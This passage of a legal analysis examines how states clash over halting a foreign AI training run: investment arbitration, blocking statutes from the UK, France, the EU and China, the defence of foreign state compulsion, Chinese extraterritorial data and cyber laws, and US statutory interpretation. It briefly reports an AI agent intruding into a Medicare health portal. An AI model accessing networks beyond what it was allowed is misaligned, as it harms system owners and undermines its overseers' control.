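Some measures could also bring claims from companies, because many treaties let a foreign investor take a government to arbitration for expropriation or unfair treatment. In September 2025 the Dutch government took power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, citing the security of chip supplies. An Amsterdam court soon suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive. The government suspended its order in November, but the dispute continued. Turner (2026) reported in December 2026, in *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution*, that Wingtech was seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands in arbitration while also litigating in Dutch and Chinese courts. No tribunal has yet ruled on the claim.

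The Netherlands acted against a company on its own soil, whereas the developer's $4 billion run is in the host state. Investment treaties normally protect only investments in the territory of the state that interferes with them, so the developer could probably claim only for what it owns in the regulating state, such as its 20-person office. The regulating state would risk more if it closed its market to a developer with a large subsidiary there. It could defend an even-handed safety rule by citing *Philip Morris v Uruguay* (2016), in which a tribunal rejected the tobacco company's claim over strict packaging laws.

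The host state could face claims too. If it put the developer under an administrator to keep the run going, as the French courts did with Fruehauf, the parent in the regulating state could seek compensation for losing control of its 60 per cent stake.

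## Blocking statutes and counter-sanction laws

A host state that objects to a halt statute can pass a blocking statute, which forbids people to obey the halt statute. Blocking statutes raise few jurisdictional questions, because the host state is mostly regulating what people do on its own territory. The difficulty is practical, since each state threatens to punish the developer's staff, owners and suppliers for doing what the other demands.

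A complete blocking statute has six parts. A trigger, either a fixed list or a minister's decision, determines which foreign laws the statute covers. A ban on compliance forbids people to obey those laws. A non-recognition rule keeps local courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on them, and a recovery clause lets people sue for money the foreign law has cost them. The last two parts are penalties for breaking the ban and exemptions for people who would be seriously harmed by obeying it. Exemptions are hard to design because granting them freely makes the statute block very little, but refusing them punishes the state's own companies for another government's decision.

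### The British, French and European versions

| | United Kingdom, 1980 | France, 1968 | EU, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A minister's order against a foreign trade measure | A foreign request for sensitive business information or evidence | A foreign law on the regulation's list |
| Ban | Obeying the measure, if the minister so directs | Giving or seeking the information, unless a treaty allows it | Obeying the listed law, directly or through a subsidiary |
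| Foreign judgments | No enforcement of multiple damages | No rule | No recognition if based on a listed law |
| Recovery | The part of multiple damages beyond compensation | None | Losses the listed law caused, including legal costs |
| Maximum penalty | A fine | Six months in prison and €18,000, or €90,000 for a company | Each member state decides |
| Exemption | The minister may allow exceptions | Only under treaties | The Commission may authorise compliance to avoid serious damage |

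During the 1982 dispute over the Siberian pipeline, the British trade secretary used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to forbid companies to obey the American controls. The Act's recovery clause is a response to American competition law, which lets a successful plaintiff collect three times its loss.

French prosecutors have rarely used the 1968 law. In the best-known case, France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine in 2007 on a lawyer who had sought information for an American lawsuit. The US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that the law did not prevent American judges from ordering French companies to produce documents, and lower courts have often ordered this because they saw little risk of prosecution in France.

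The EU adopted Regulation 2271/96 in response to American laws that penalised foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. In August 2018, after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, the EU added the renewed Iran sanctions to the regulation's list of blocked laws. The EU model would suit the host state in the running example best, because its legislature would only have to list the halt statute. The French model would only obstruct a regulating state's efforts to get the training logs.

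### *Bank Melli* and what companies did

The leading judgment on the EU regulation, *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), concerned telephone and internet lines that Telekom Deutschland supplied to the Hamburg branch of an Iranian bank. In November 2018, days after the United States put the bank back on its sanctions list, Telekom cancelled all the contracts with immediate effect and gave no reason. Its parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States.

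The EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on compliance applied even though no American authority had ordered Telekom to do anything. A company may cancel a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests at first sight that it did so to obey a listed law, it has to prove that it had another reason. If it can't, a court may annul the cancellation unless that would cause the company disproportionate financial loss. A company that never applied for an exemption weakens its case.

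On this reasoning, a cloud company that cut off the developer a week after the halt statute passed would have to explain its decision, but a violation would be much harder to prove if the company waited for the contract to expire.

Indirect evidence suggests that most large European companies obeyed the Iran sanctions anyway, but nobody has a reliable count, partly because companies that obeyed have good reason to give a commercial explanation. EU imports from Iran fell from about €10 billion in 2017 to less than €1 billion in 2019. Most of those imports were oil, which some buyers might have replaced for other reasons, but the sanctions are the obvious cause. The French oil company Total gave up a large Iranian gas project in the same month that the EU updated its list. Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX to help traders avoid American banks, but it completed only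 one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

The difference in penalties explains much of this. The French bank BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay American authorities $8.9 billion for sanctions violations, while the maximum German fine for breaking the EU ban is €500,000.

Enforcement has occasionally had some effect. In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans because an American fund was buying it. Austria opened proceedings against the bank, the United States granted a licence, and BAWAG restored the accounts. The proceedings succeeded because the American government was willing to make an exception in a minor case.

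### China's rules of 2021

China has built the most extensive system of this kind. Its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, issued blocking rules in January 2021. They apply when a foreign law improperly restricts normal business between Chinese parties and a third country, in breach of international law. Chinese parties must report such restrictions within 30 days. If a committee of government departments finds the foreign law improper, the ministry can forbid people to recognise, enforce or obey it. The rules allow warnings and fines but set no maximum fine, according to Morrison Foerster's *2026年中国反制裁制度最新进展* (2026).

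The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed in June 2021. It lets the government retaliate by freezing assets, refusing visas and banning transactions. Mondaq's *China Tightens Sanctions And Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* counts two additions to its list in 2022, seven in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Most were defence companies that sell little or nothing to China, so the effect was largely symbolic.

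Article 12 of the law may matter more to ordinary companies, because it lets Chinese parties sue anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign measures against them. Morrison Foerster describes two recent suits:

- Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company, sent about $40 million through two American banks in 2023 to pay a Hong Kong company for oil. The money never arrived. The United States later sanctioned the Hong Kong company over alleged links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the banks reported that they had frozen the money or released it to the US Treasury. Haiyue, which was not itself under sanctions, sued the banks in Beijing and Shanghai in early 2026.
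- Wingtech, which is also pursuing the Netherlands in arbitration, sued its subsidiary Nexperia and some executives in May 2026 for about $1.2 billion. It wants the court to order them to get the Dutch measures ended or, failing that, to return full ownership of Nexperia to Wingtech.

Chinese courts had accepted both of Haiyue's cases but had not decided them. A foreign defendant without a base in China may still be sued there, because a 2024 amendment lets Chinese courts hear cases that have "other appropriate connections" with the country, as Lin explains in *Other Appropriate Connections* (2024).

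### Decree 835

The State Council, China's cabinet, went further with Decree 835 in April 2026. Premier Li Qiang signed the decree on 7 April and the government published it on 13 April, and sources disagree about when it took effect. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* treats it as in force from the signing. Reed Smith, another law firm, dates its promulgation to 13 April and states that it took effect on publication. The later date is safer, because the public could not have read the decree before then.

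The decree has 20 articles and covers any kind of foreign measure, not only restrictions on trade with third countries. Under Article 6, the Ministry of Justice leads the decision on whether a measure is improper. Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026) reproduces the factors it must weigh:

- whether the measure violates international law and the basic norms of international relations
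- whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct it regulates
- whether the measure endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or harms the rights of Chinese citizens and organisations
- any other relevant factor

The second factor resembles the "genuine connection" of customary international law. But the article does not make it decisive, and the third factor concerns China's own interests. SCMP reports that the European Chamber of Commerce in China complained of "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion".

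Once the ministry announces a finding, nobody may carry out the measure or help others do so. Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) infers from the wording that foreigners cannot, although a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary can.

The government can also issue what the decree calls a prohibition order, which tells a particular person or company to stop complying. Breaking one can lead to fines and to limits on trade, data transfers and travel. *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (CTILS, 2026), a commentary by Chinese lawyers, emphasises that these penalties follow only if someone disobeys such an order. Until then, the main risk is a private suit under Article 14, which lets injured Chinese parties claim compensation.

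Article 8 creates a "malicious entity list" of foreigners who promote improper measures or take part in carrying them out. The government can expel them, freeze their assets in China and forbid Chinese parties to deal with them or with organisations they control. According to the CTILS commentary, the list will probably be mainly for politicians, think tanks and scholars. Debevoise likewise thinks "promote" could cover lobbyists, but the wording on taking part could easily cover a company.

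Article 4 asserts China's authority over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate nexus" to the country. If another state also claims jurisdiction over that conduct, the article suggests treaties, diplomacy or consultation. Jones Day's *Caught In The Crossfire* calls Article 4 the clearest signal yet that China intends to build long-arm jurisdiction against foreign sanctions. The CTILS commentary reads it as a general grant of power, separate from the blocking provisions. Zheng, Ying and colleagues, lawyers at a Chinese firm, read the ban on helping to carry out improper measures as covering organisations inside and outside China. A blocking statute with that scope is itself extraterritorial, so China, like the other state, needs a connection to the foreign company.

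### The first orders

On 2 May 2026 MOFCOM issued its first blocking order. The United States had put five Chinese oil refiners on its sanctions list over alleged purchases of Iranian oil, and the order prohibited recognizing, enforcing or complying with those sanctions. According to Reed Smith, the ministry relied on the 2021 blocking rules, the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law with the rules that implement it, and China's laws on national security and foreign relations. Reed Smith does not list Decree 835, which was already in force, probably because Article 19 of the decree leaves foreign restrictions on trade with third countries to the existing rules.

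The American sanctions required banks and insurers in China to refuse business that the order forbade them to refuse. 赵 and 童 (2026), in *商务部发布对美国SDN制裁措施的阻断性禁令*, advise that ending a contract that has really become impossible to perform does not usually breach the order, but that refusing a deal that could still go ahead might. The same month, President Trump said he was considering lifting the sanctions, according to press reports that Morrison Foerster cites.

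China first used Decree 835 against the EU. On 15 May and 19 August, the Ministry of Justice announced that the EU had improperly demanded information from inside China while investigating foreign subsidies to Nuctech, a maker of security scanners, and JD.com, a retailer. CMS notes that the August announcement limited only the flow of information, not the EU's right to investigate JD.com, and did not specify which requests were excessive. CMS had found no prohibition order and no public use of the malicious entity list by then.

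These announcements are a closer precedent for AI than the refinery order. A host state could let the regulating state investigate the developer but forbid anyone in the data centre to send that state training logs. This would make it harder for the regulating state to prove how much computation the training run had used.

If the host state copied China's system, it would need something like Decree 835 as well as the 2021 rules to block the halt statute, because the 2021 rules protect trade with third countries and a halt statute stops work inside the host state.

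### American bills against foreign online rules

The United States also has a tradition of shielding its companies from foreign law. The SPEECH Act of 2010 bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that do not meet American free speech standards. More recent proposals respond to European online safety and sustainability laws.

The No Censors on our Shores Act would keep out or deport foreign officials who censor Americans' speech. A House committee approved it in February 2025. The PROTECT USA Act, introduced in the Senate in March 2025, comes closer to a full blocking statute. It would forbid certain American companies from obeying foreign rules on sustainability checks, bar recognition of judgments based on those rules, and let the companies sue. Wyoming legislators proposed the GRANITE Act for the 2026 session. It would let people in the state sue foreign governments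 that tried to censor them. None of these bills appears to have become law.

A federal statute is an obstacle to the Wyoming proposal because it determines when anyone may sue a foreign state in an American court. The visa proposal required less action from Congress. In December 2025 the State Department barred a former EU commissioner, Thierry Breton, and four other Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor.

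### Two orders at once

Suppose the host state adopts a blocking statute that has all six parts and lists the halt statute, and the developer rents its computers from the local subsidiary of a cloud company based in the regulating state.

| Who | What the regulating state wants | What the host state wants | Where they are exposed | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 staff in the regulating state | Stop work | Keep working | Regulating state | Stop |
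| 60 citizens abroad | Stop work | Keep working | Homes and pay in the host state, often family and savings in the other | Divided |
| 120 foreign staff | Stop work, if the statute covers them | Keep working | Mostly host state | Continue |
| Parent company | Use its 60% stake to end the run | Leave the run alone | Mostly regulating state, plus the stake itself | Obey the regulating state |
| Cloud operator | Switch off the machines | Keep them on | Headquarters in one state, data centre in the other | Depends on the host state's remedies |
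| Chip supplier | Stop deliveries and updates | Honour its contracts | Mostly regulating state | Stop supplying |

The 60 citizens on the staff have the hardest choice. The blocking statute makes it an offence to leave because of the halt statute, but an engineer can resign without giving a reason, just as Telekom gave none when it cancelled its contracts. International conventions on forced labour also make it hard for a state to compel someone to work. A blocking statute is therefore unlikely to keep anyone at the data centre who wants to go home.

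The parent can instruct the directors it appointed, but a host-state court could suspend its voting rights or, as a French court did in the Fruehauf case, appoint an administrator. The parent could then tell the regulating state that it had tried to comply.

The cloud operator's decision depends on which choice costs it less. Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping the machines running carries a 50 per cent chance of a $2 billion fine from its home state, an expected cost of $1 billion. A host-state fine of €500,000 for shutting them down would hardly affect its decision. But a recovery clause would let the developer sue the operator for the $6 billion profit it had expected from the model. If a local court awarded a third of that, the developer could collect $2 billion by seizing the data centre, and keeping the machines on would be cheaper. A recovery clause backed by local assets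 is probably a stronger threat than the fines in existing blocking statutes.

The chip supplier has much less to lose in the host state. China's supply chain rules of April 2026, adopted alongside Decree 835, would let the government ban a foreign company from trading there if it cut off Chinese customers without a proper commercial reason. Debevoise thinks this could include cutting them off to comply with foreign export controls. Such a threat works for a country with a large market, but a small host state that needs the chips would hurt itself by banning the supplier.

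### The defence of foreign state compulsion

A defendant on trial in the regulating state may plead that the host state ordered the conduct at issue, a defence American courts call foreign state compulsion. In *Interamerican Refining v Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), oil companies had refused to supply crude oil to an American refiner because the Venezuelan government had forbidden the sales. A federal court held that this was a complete defence to a competition claim. Permission from the host state is not enough, which is also why the London reinsurers lost in *Hartford Fire*.

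A blocking statute may not be enough to give the developer a defence. In *United States v Brodie* (2001), a federal court refused to dismiss charges against executives accused of selling to Cuba through foreign subsidiaries. Canadian and British measures forbade companies to obey the American embargo, but did not require anyone to trade with Cuba. Similarly, a law that forbids the developer to obey the halt statute does not require it to train a model. The host state would give the developer a better defence by ordering it to finish the training run.

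Courts also have to decide whether foreign law actually required the conduct at issue. When American buyers accused Chinese vitamin C makers of fixing prices, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) told the court that Chinese law had required it. The trial judge was not persuaded, and the plaintiffs won a judgment of about $147 million. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that judges should give such statements respectful consideration but need not accept them. An appeals court dismissed the case on comity grounds in 2021, after concluding that Chinese law had required the price fixing.

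Under the *Restatement (Fourth)*, a court has discretion to excuse a violation compelled by foreign law, or to reduce the penalty, if the defendant would probably have suffered severe sanctions under that law and had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. The cloud operator's local subsidiary could meet both conditions if it had applied for an exemption and the host state had refused. The parent company would find this harder, because the host state cannot compel decisions that the parent's directors make in the regulating state.

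The developer would probably fail the good-faith condition because it moved to the host state after the halt statute passed, and its case would be weaker still if it had asked the host state for the blocking order. The regulating state's legislature could also exclude the defence. The Harvard draft's protection for foreigners acting under local compulsion is not binding, so an engineer who finished the run under orders might still face arrest when visiting the regulating state.

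## How Chinese law reaches AI activity abroad

China counters foreign claims of jurisdiction with blocking rules, but it also applies many of its own laws to conduct abroad. Resar counts at least twelve Chinese statutes that rest on the protective principle, most of them enacted or amended since 2019. None of the provisions below limits the size of a training run, but several could apply to a foreign AI developer.

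| Provision | In force | Closest recognised basis | Must harm occur first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 2 | September 2021 | Protective principle, effects, passive personality | Yes, on its wording |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 3 | November 2021 | Effects on people in China | No |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 77 | January 2026 in its present form | Protective principle, plus territory if someone enters a Chinese network | No, but an asset freeze requires severe consequences |
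| Dual-use export regulations, Article 49 | December 2024 | Protective principle, with Chinese origin as the trigger | No |
| Decree 834, Article 15 | April 2026 | Effects on Chinese companies and supply chains | No, a threat of substantial damage is enough |
| Hong Kong National Security Law, Article 38 | June 2020 | Protective principle | No |

### Training on Chinese data

Article 2 of the Data Security Law applies to data handling abroad that harms "the national security, the public interest, or the lawful rights and interests" of Chinese citizens or organisations (*Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project, 2021). Handling includes collecting, storing, using and processing data, and "data" means any record in electronic or other form. Training a model involves all four activities, and the model's weights are an electronic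 record. The article could therefore apply to the training run itself, whereas most rules on market access or chips apply only to a sale or delivery.

The word "harm" is the main limit on the article's reach. If a developer trained a model on a leaked list of Chinese military suppliers, Chinese authorities could call its use a harm. If the developer trained on public web pages, they would struggle to identify any harm before someone misused the model. Chinese officials defended the law at the World Trade Organization under the "internationally accepted principle of protective jurisdiction". That principle does not require an effect, so the article is narrower than its official justification. But the article does not specify a penalty for foreigners or explain whether a danger can count as harm, which leaves the authorities considerable discretion.

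The Personal Information Protection Law has a more precise test. According to DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, Article 3 covers the handling abroad of personal information about people in China if the purpose is to provide them with products or services, or to analyse or assess their activities. *Extraterritorial Application of Chinese Personal Information Protection Law* compares the article with the EU's data protection law, which both conditions closely follow. Article 3 also has a third category, absent from the EU law, for other circumstances set out in "laws and administrative regulations". China's cabinet could use this category to add AI training by regulation.

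Suppose a foreign developer copies 50 million social media posts by people in Shanghai and trains a chatbot on them. If it plans to offer the chatbot in China, the first test probably covers the training, because the developer already intends to serve people there before it sells anything. If it keeps its products out of China, as OpenAI has long done, the first test is not met. Whether the second test is met is doubtful, because a model that learns to predict the next word is not assessing any particular person. A model built to profile people would be.

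The law's practical force comes from measures the regulator can take within China. A foreign company that falls under Article 3 must appoint a representative in China. If the company violates Chinese citizens' rights, the regulator can restrict or ban the transfer of personal information to it.

### An agent inside Chinese networks

Before 2026, the Cybersecurity Law's clause on foreigners covered only attacks and similar acts against critical information infrastructure, such as energy networks, and only if they had grave consequences. An amendment widened it, as the Library of Congress's *China* (2026) explains. Article 77 now covers people and organisations abroad that "engage in activities that endanger the cybersecurity of the PRC", as translated in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).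 If the consequences are severe, the authorities can also freeze assets or impose "other necessary sanctions".

If an AI agent did to a Chinese health portal what OpenAI's agent did to Medicare's, the new clause would probably apply, though the old one probably would not have covered such a minor intrusion. The developer could not easily avoid the clause by calling the incident unintentional, because the law's definition of cybersecurity includes preventing "accidents affecting networks".

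The consequences might still be mild. For a company that illegally enters a network without committing a crime, the law sets a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or about $15,000 to $147,000. An asset freeze would be much worse, but only for a developer with money in China.

An intrusion into a Chinese computer already gives China territorial jurisdiction, as the Medicare breach gave Australia, so Article 77's wider wording matters more for conduct that involves no intrusion. Article 29 forbids anyone to supply tools "specifically used" for network intrusion. That would not cover a general-purpose model but might cover one trained for hacking. Chinese authorities could go further and argue that training a model to find flaws in Chinese networks endangers those networks even if nobody uses it, and Article 77 does not rule this out. This argument would give China a claim against a foreign defence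 laboratory much like the one the regulating state's rival could make under the protective principle.

### Chinese minerals and technology

China's Export Control Law of 2020 makes foreigners liable if they break its rules and endanger China's security or interests. The 2024 regulations on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, define most of what this clause covers. According to CSET, the regulations apply to exports from China and to transfers by Chinese citizens and companies to foreigners. These are ordinary claims of jurisdiction based on territory and nationality.

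Article 49 goes further by providing that the commerce ministry "may require" foreign suppliers to comply when they provide certain items to particular countries or buyers, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's new export control regulations*. The American law firm Pillsbury lists three kinds of item: foreign goods that contain Chinese dual-use items, foreign goods made with Chinese technology, and dual-use items from China itself.

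Article 49 of China's dual-use export control regulations covers foreign goods that contain certain Chinese items and foreign goods made with certain Chinese technologies. Covington's *China Promulgates New Dual Use Export Control Regulations* (2024) compares the first kind with the American "de minimis" rule on foreign goods containing American parts, and the second with the foreign direct product rule. It notes that Article 49 sets no percentage and names no technologies. The Ministry of Commerce therefore has to activate the controls, whereas the American rules apply automatically to anything that meets their conditions.

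The ministry could in principle use this power for AI models as well as minerals. Many foreign developers adapt open-weight models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. If the ministry listed a Chinese training technique as dual-use, it could claim authority over some models that foreigners build with it. The United States claimed similar authority in its January 2025 framework, which covered weights trained abroad on advanced chips.

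### Announcement 61

On 9 October 2025 the ministry issued Announcement 61, which covers rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and chipmaking materials. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes this as China's first extraterritorial export control on foreign-made items. The translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) sets out when someone outside China needs a Chinese licence to ship listed goods from one foreign country to another:

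- the goods are foreign-made, and certain Chinese rare earths account for at least 0.1 per cent of their value
- the goods are foreign-made with Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet-making
- the goods come from China.

The ministry would normally refuse licences for military users and for blacklisted companies, including subsidiaries in which such a company controls at least 50 per cent. It would decide case by case on goods used to make chips at 14 nanometres or below, or to research AI "with potential military uses".

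The American de minimis threshold is usually 25 per cent, but it is 10 per cent for a few destinations and zero for some products. China's is far lower, but it would cause more trouble for suppliers of spare parts than for sellers of complete AI servers. Suppose a Taiwanese company makes a $20 cooling fan containing 5 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium, a rare earth that helps magnets withstand heat. The dysprosium is 0.25 per cent of the fan's value, so shipping the fan to a data centre in the host state would need a Chinese licence. A $300,000 AI server with 12 of these fans would contain 60 cents' worth, or 0.0002 per cent, and would not need a licence on this ground.

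The first two parts of the rule were due to start on 1 December 2025 but never took effect. The third applied for about four weeks. After President Trump met President Xi in South Korea, *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), from China's Ministry of Commerce, suspended Announcement 61 and five related announcements until 10 November 2026. Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) describes this alongside Washington's suspension of its Affiliates Rule, which had extended American export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms.

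On 9 November 2026 the ministry extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). The trade truce between China and the United States expires the same day, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China also extended until 27 January its suspension of a separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and some other materials to the United States. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the control system remains in place, including a ban on exports for American military use. On 25 November the United States announced plans for new tariffs, including 20 per cent on China, which may make another extension harder to negotiate.

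### Refusing to supply Chinese customers

The supply chain rules in Decree 834 let China ban a foreign company from trading there for cutting off Chinese customers. Article 15 lets the government investigate foreigners who interrupt normal dealings with Chinese parties "in violation of normal market transaction principles" or otherwise discriminate against them. Debevoise treats damage to China's supply chains, or the threat of it, as a separate ground. The government can also bar a company's staff from entering China or cancel their right to work there. People in China who violate these measures may be unable to leave.

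Article 15 could apply to an AI company that refuses to sell to some customers. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from using its models, even those based outside China. Chinese authorities could call that discrimination. The article would be of little use against a developer that trains a large model and sells it to anyone. Steptoe, another law firm, expects the government's list of key sectors to include batteries, lithium and rare earths, although the scope of the list was unclear when the decree came out.

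Article 15 makes a fairly modest jurisdictional claim, because its penalties mostly deny foreigners access to China, as refusing a visa does.

### Article 38 in Hong Kong

The 2020 National Security Law for Hong Kong punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, with sentences of up to life in prison. Under Article 38 it also applies to offences committed "from outside the Region by a person who is not a permanent resident", even if the person has no tie to Hong Kong or China. Officials justify this reach under the protective principle. At a 2021 forum held by Hong Kong's justice department, one speaker argued that the principle applies even if the other state approves of the conduct. On that view, a licence from the host state would not give an AI developer a defence.

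None of the four offences covers training an AI model. If an AI agent shut down Hong Kong's power grid, that would be terrorism only if someone had used the agent for a political aim, so an accident would not count. Collusion is a more realistic risk for AI companies, because it includes asking a foreign country to impose sanctions on Hong Kong or China. If a court treated chip export controls as sanctions, an AI executive in California who urged Congress to tighten them could be committing an offence.

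### Cases against people abroad

Article 38 has produced the best-known cases. In July 2020 Samuel Chu, an American living in Los Angeles, learned that Hong Kong had issued a warrant for his arrest. He had last visited the city in 2019, before the law existed. In 2023 Hong Kong's police announced warrants for 13 more activists overseas, including another American, Joey Siu, and offered rewards for information about them. The United States and Britain suspended their extradition agreements with Hong Kong after the law took effect, but India, Singapore, South Korea and Portugal, among others, kept theirs. The main result for these activists is that they can no longer safely visit many countries.

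Resar also discusses Mika Yuen, a Hong Kong student who received a two-month sentence in 2023, mostly for posts she had written in Japan, although the court accepted that few people had read them. The charge was sedition under an older law, Yuen was from Hong Kong, and her lawyer did not challenge the law's reach abroad. Her case is better evidence of how harshly Hong Kong punishes speech than of how its courts would apply Article 38 to foreigners.

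Mainland authorities have arrested people who arrived after allegedly breaking the law elsewhere. Officers detained Kai Li, a New York businessman, during a visit to Shanghai in 2016. He received a ten-year sentence for espionage and returned home in a prisoner exchange in 2024. In April 2025, police in Harbin offered rewards for three people accused of hacking the Asian Winter Games for the US National Security Agency. That was a criminal investigation, so it is weak evidence of how the authorities will use Article 77.

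Far fewer cases are known under the data and supply chain clauses. In a case made public in 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court awarded 20,000 yuan to a guest who had sued a French hotel group for sending his booking data abroad. Steptoe describes another case from that year in which a Chinese company recovered money that a foreign business had withheld because of American sanctions. In April 2026 Debevoise found that China had used its earlier countermeasures "relatively rarely". There is no well-known penalty against a foreign AI developer under any of these provisions.

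Most of these results depended on someone entering China or having business there, so an engineer who never visits faces little risk unless she travels to a country willing to extradite her.

### Is China consistent?

China has objected for years to what it calls American "long-arm jurisdiction". In February 2023 its foreign ministry published a report accusing the United States of regulating foreigners on the basis of very weak connections, such as clearing a payment in dollars. Less than three years later, China claimed authority over foreign goods in which its rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value.

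Chinese officials and scholars defend the reach of Chinese law abroad in two main ways. The first is that China regulates only conduct with a real link to China, which Decree 835 calls an "appropriate connection". A Chinese consulate has likewise described the Hong Kong law as consistent with international law and with many countries' criminal codes. The second is that China is responding to other countries' actions. Article 26 of the Data Security Law lets China take "reciprocal measures" against countries that discriminate against it in data or data technology. Announcement 61 came ten days after the American Affiliates Rule, and the two governments suspended them together.

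Critics reply that China is doing what it condemns. Zhengxin Huo and Man Yip, legal scholars in China and Singapore whom Resar quotes, describe China as "tracing the steps of the USA". Resar considers China's protective jurisdiction unmatched in scope, though she thinks the American system comes closest. She also says that American courts tend to apply the protective principle case by case, whereas China's legislature writes it into one statute after another.

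The first defence works for some of these clauses, because an intrusion into a Chinese network and the profiling of people in Shanghai both have a clear link to China. The link is much weaker for a fan containing 5 cents' worth of dysprosium, or for a speech in Los Angeles. The defence is further weakened because Decree 835 does not define "appropriate connection", as Steptoe points out.

The second defence explains why China introduced and then suspended Announcement 61, but it does not justify the rule's scope. The rule covered exporters in every foreign country, including companies whose governments had done nothing to China. The announcement cites China's security and interests and does not mention American measures.

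The United States cannot easily object to the rare earth rule, because its own chip rules also apply to goods abroad based on their origin. But China presents its rule partly as retaliation, which suggests it does not yet believe that every state has a general right to regulate goods this way.

### Rules written for AI

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI are narrower than any of these laws. They cover services offered to the public in China and exclude companies that develop models without offering them there. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked inside China. This is ordinary territorial jurisdiction and would not affect a foreign training run.

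A general AI law might go further. In 2023 a group led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a model law, which has no legal force. Its article on scope covers AI research and development abroad that affects, or may affect, China's national security, its public interest or the rights of its people. Unlike Article 2 of the Data Security Law, this wording would not require harm to have occurred, so it could apply to a foreign training run from the first day.

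## The presumption against extraterritoriality and the drafting of halt statutes

A legislature may have the right under international law to regulate a foreign training run and still fail to do so, because judges in many countries read a statute that is silent about conduct abroad as covering only conduct at home. They assume that legislators had their own territory in mind. American lawyers call this the presumption against extraterritoriality. It is a rule for reading statutes and does not limit the legislature's power, so clear wording overcomes it. American judges apply it even when no foreign law conflicts with the statute.

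### The American test

The modern test begins with the US Supreme Court's *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010). The bank had bought HomeSide, a Florida mortgage company, and in 2001 it wrote down HomeSide's value by more than $2 billion. Australians who had bought the bank's shares on foreign exchanges sued in New York, claiming that managers in Florida had manipulated HomeSide's financial models. For decades, appeals courts had allowed such suits if enough of the fraud or its effects occurred in the United States, reasoning that Congress would have wanted this. The Supreme Court rejected that approach: "When a statute gives no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none."

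The investors also argued that they wanted only a domestic application of the law, since the deception took place in Florida. The Court replied that nearly every case has some contact with the United States, so a judge must identify the provision's "focus". Here the focus was the purchase and sale of shares, which had happened abroad. Stephan (2010), in *Morrison v. Nat'l Australia Bank Ltd*, concludes that Congress must clearly indicate that it wants American law to apply, even where international law permits it.

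In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch* (2013), Nigerians accused Dutch and British oil companies of helping Nigeria's government commit human rights abuses. They sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue over certain breaches of international law. The Supreme Court ruled against them because all the relevant conduct had taken place outside the United States. It held that neither the companies' "mere corporate presence" in the country nor general words such as "any" in the statute overcame the presumption against extraterritoriality.

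In *RJR Nabisco v European Community* (2016), the European Community and 26 of its members sued an American tobacco company under RICO, a 1970 law against organised crime that punishes patterns of other listed crimes. They accused the company of taking part in a money-laundering scheme with foreign drug traffickers. The Court held that two of RICO's criminal provisions applied abroad as far as the listed crimes did, since some of those crimes plainly covered foreign conduct. But as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) recounts, it also held that private plaintiffs could sue only over an injury in the United States. A statute's criminal ban can therefore apply abroad even if its civil remedy does not.

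*RJR Nabisco* divided the test for the presumption against extraterritoriality into two steps. A judge first asks whether the provision clearly indicates that it applies abroad. If not, the judge identifies the provision's focus and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

The Supreme Court's *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023) made the last part stricter. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment, won about $96 million from former distributors that had put its trademarks on their own products, mostly in Europe. The trademark statute covers "all commerce which may lawfully be regulated by Congress", but the Court held that even this phrase did not clearly extend the statute abroad. All nine justices voted to set the judgment aside but split five to four on the reason. The majority held that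 the infringing use of the trademark had to occur in the United States. Justice Sotomayor and three others thought it was enough for consumer confusion, the statute's concern, to occur there.

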